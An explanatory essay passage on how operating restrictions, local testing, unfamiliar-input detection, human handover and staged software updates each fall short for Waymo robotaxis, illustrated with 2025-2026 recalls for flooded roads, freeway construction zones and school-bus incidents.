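Limiting where and when a system operates is often the quickest protection. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep, and carried on at a lower speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, a step that required no retraining.

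But a restriction covers only the dangers somebody has recognised, in the places where they expect them. Earlier that month, Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix, as American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports. Its cars kept using freeways in the San Francisco area, where seven of them drove between lane closure cones on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026).

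**Testing on local data** is as necessary for cars as for hospitals, and it can reveal common differences such as unfamiliar signs or road layouts. Rare ones are harder to find. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 miles on average, a car tested for 50,000 miles has a 61 per cent chance of never encountering it. Simulation can supply more examples, but only if developers think of the situation or the simulator produces it realistically. Local results also apply only to the software version tested. A car that passed every school-bus test in July 2025 could have failed in September, so developers need to repeat the important tests with each release.

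**Detecting unfamiliar inputs** helps only if the system then responds appropriately. The car at the flood, for example, had detected the water. For the construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the zone. In the first case, a warning about closed lanes might not have helped if the software still ranked another danger higher. In the second, the system may have had no sign that anything was unusual. A learned shortcut could in principle explain the failure to recognise a zone, but the report does not identify the features the software used. A more sensitive detector would catch more such cases, but it would also produce more false alarms and requests for help.

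**Handing over to a person** fails if the person is wrong, as in Austin, or too busy, as in San Francisco. One car can usually stop and wait safely on a quiet street, but it is not safe for dozens of cars to stop in front of fire engines. A deployer therefore has to plan for the largest number of cars that might need help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, told Insurance Journal that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

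**Monitoring and updating** can repair a fault across thousands of cars within days, which driver training cannot do for people. But it starts only after something has gone wrong, and the first repair may not be enough. Waymo began updating its software for construction zones on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Later, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It then issued another recall for closed freeway lanes but had no final remedy as of late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

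Updates can also introduce faults, so it is safer to try each one on a few cars first and wait long enough for faults to appear. Waymo put the August 2025 release on most of its cars in mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident came on 22 September, when cars in every city were already using the software.
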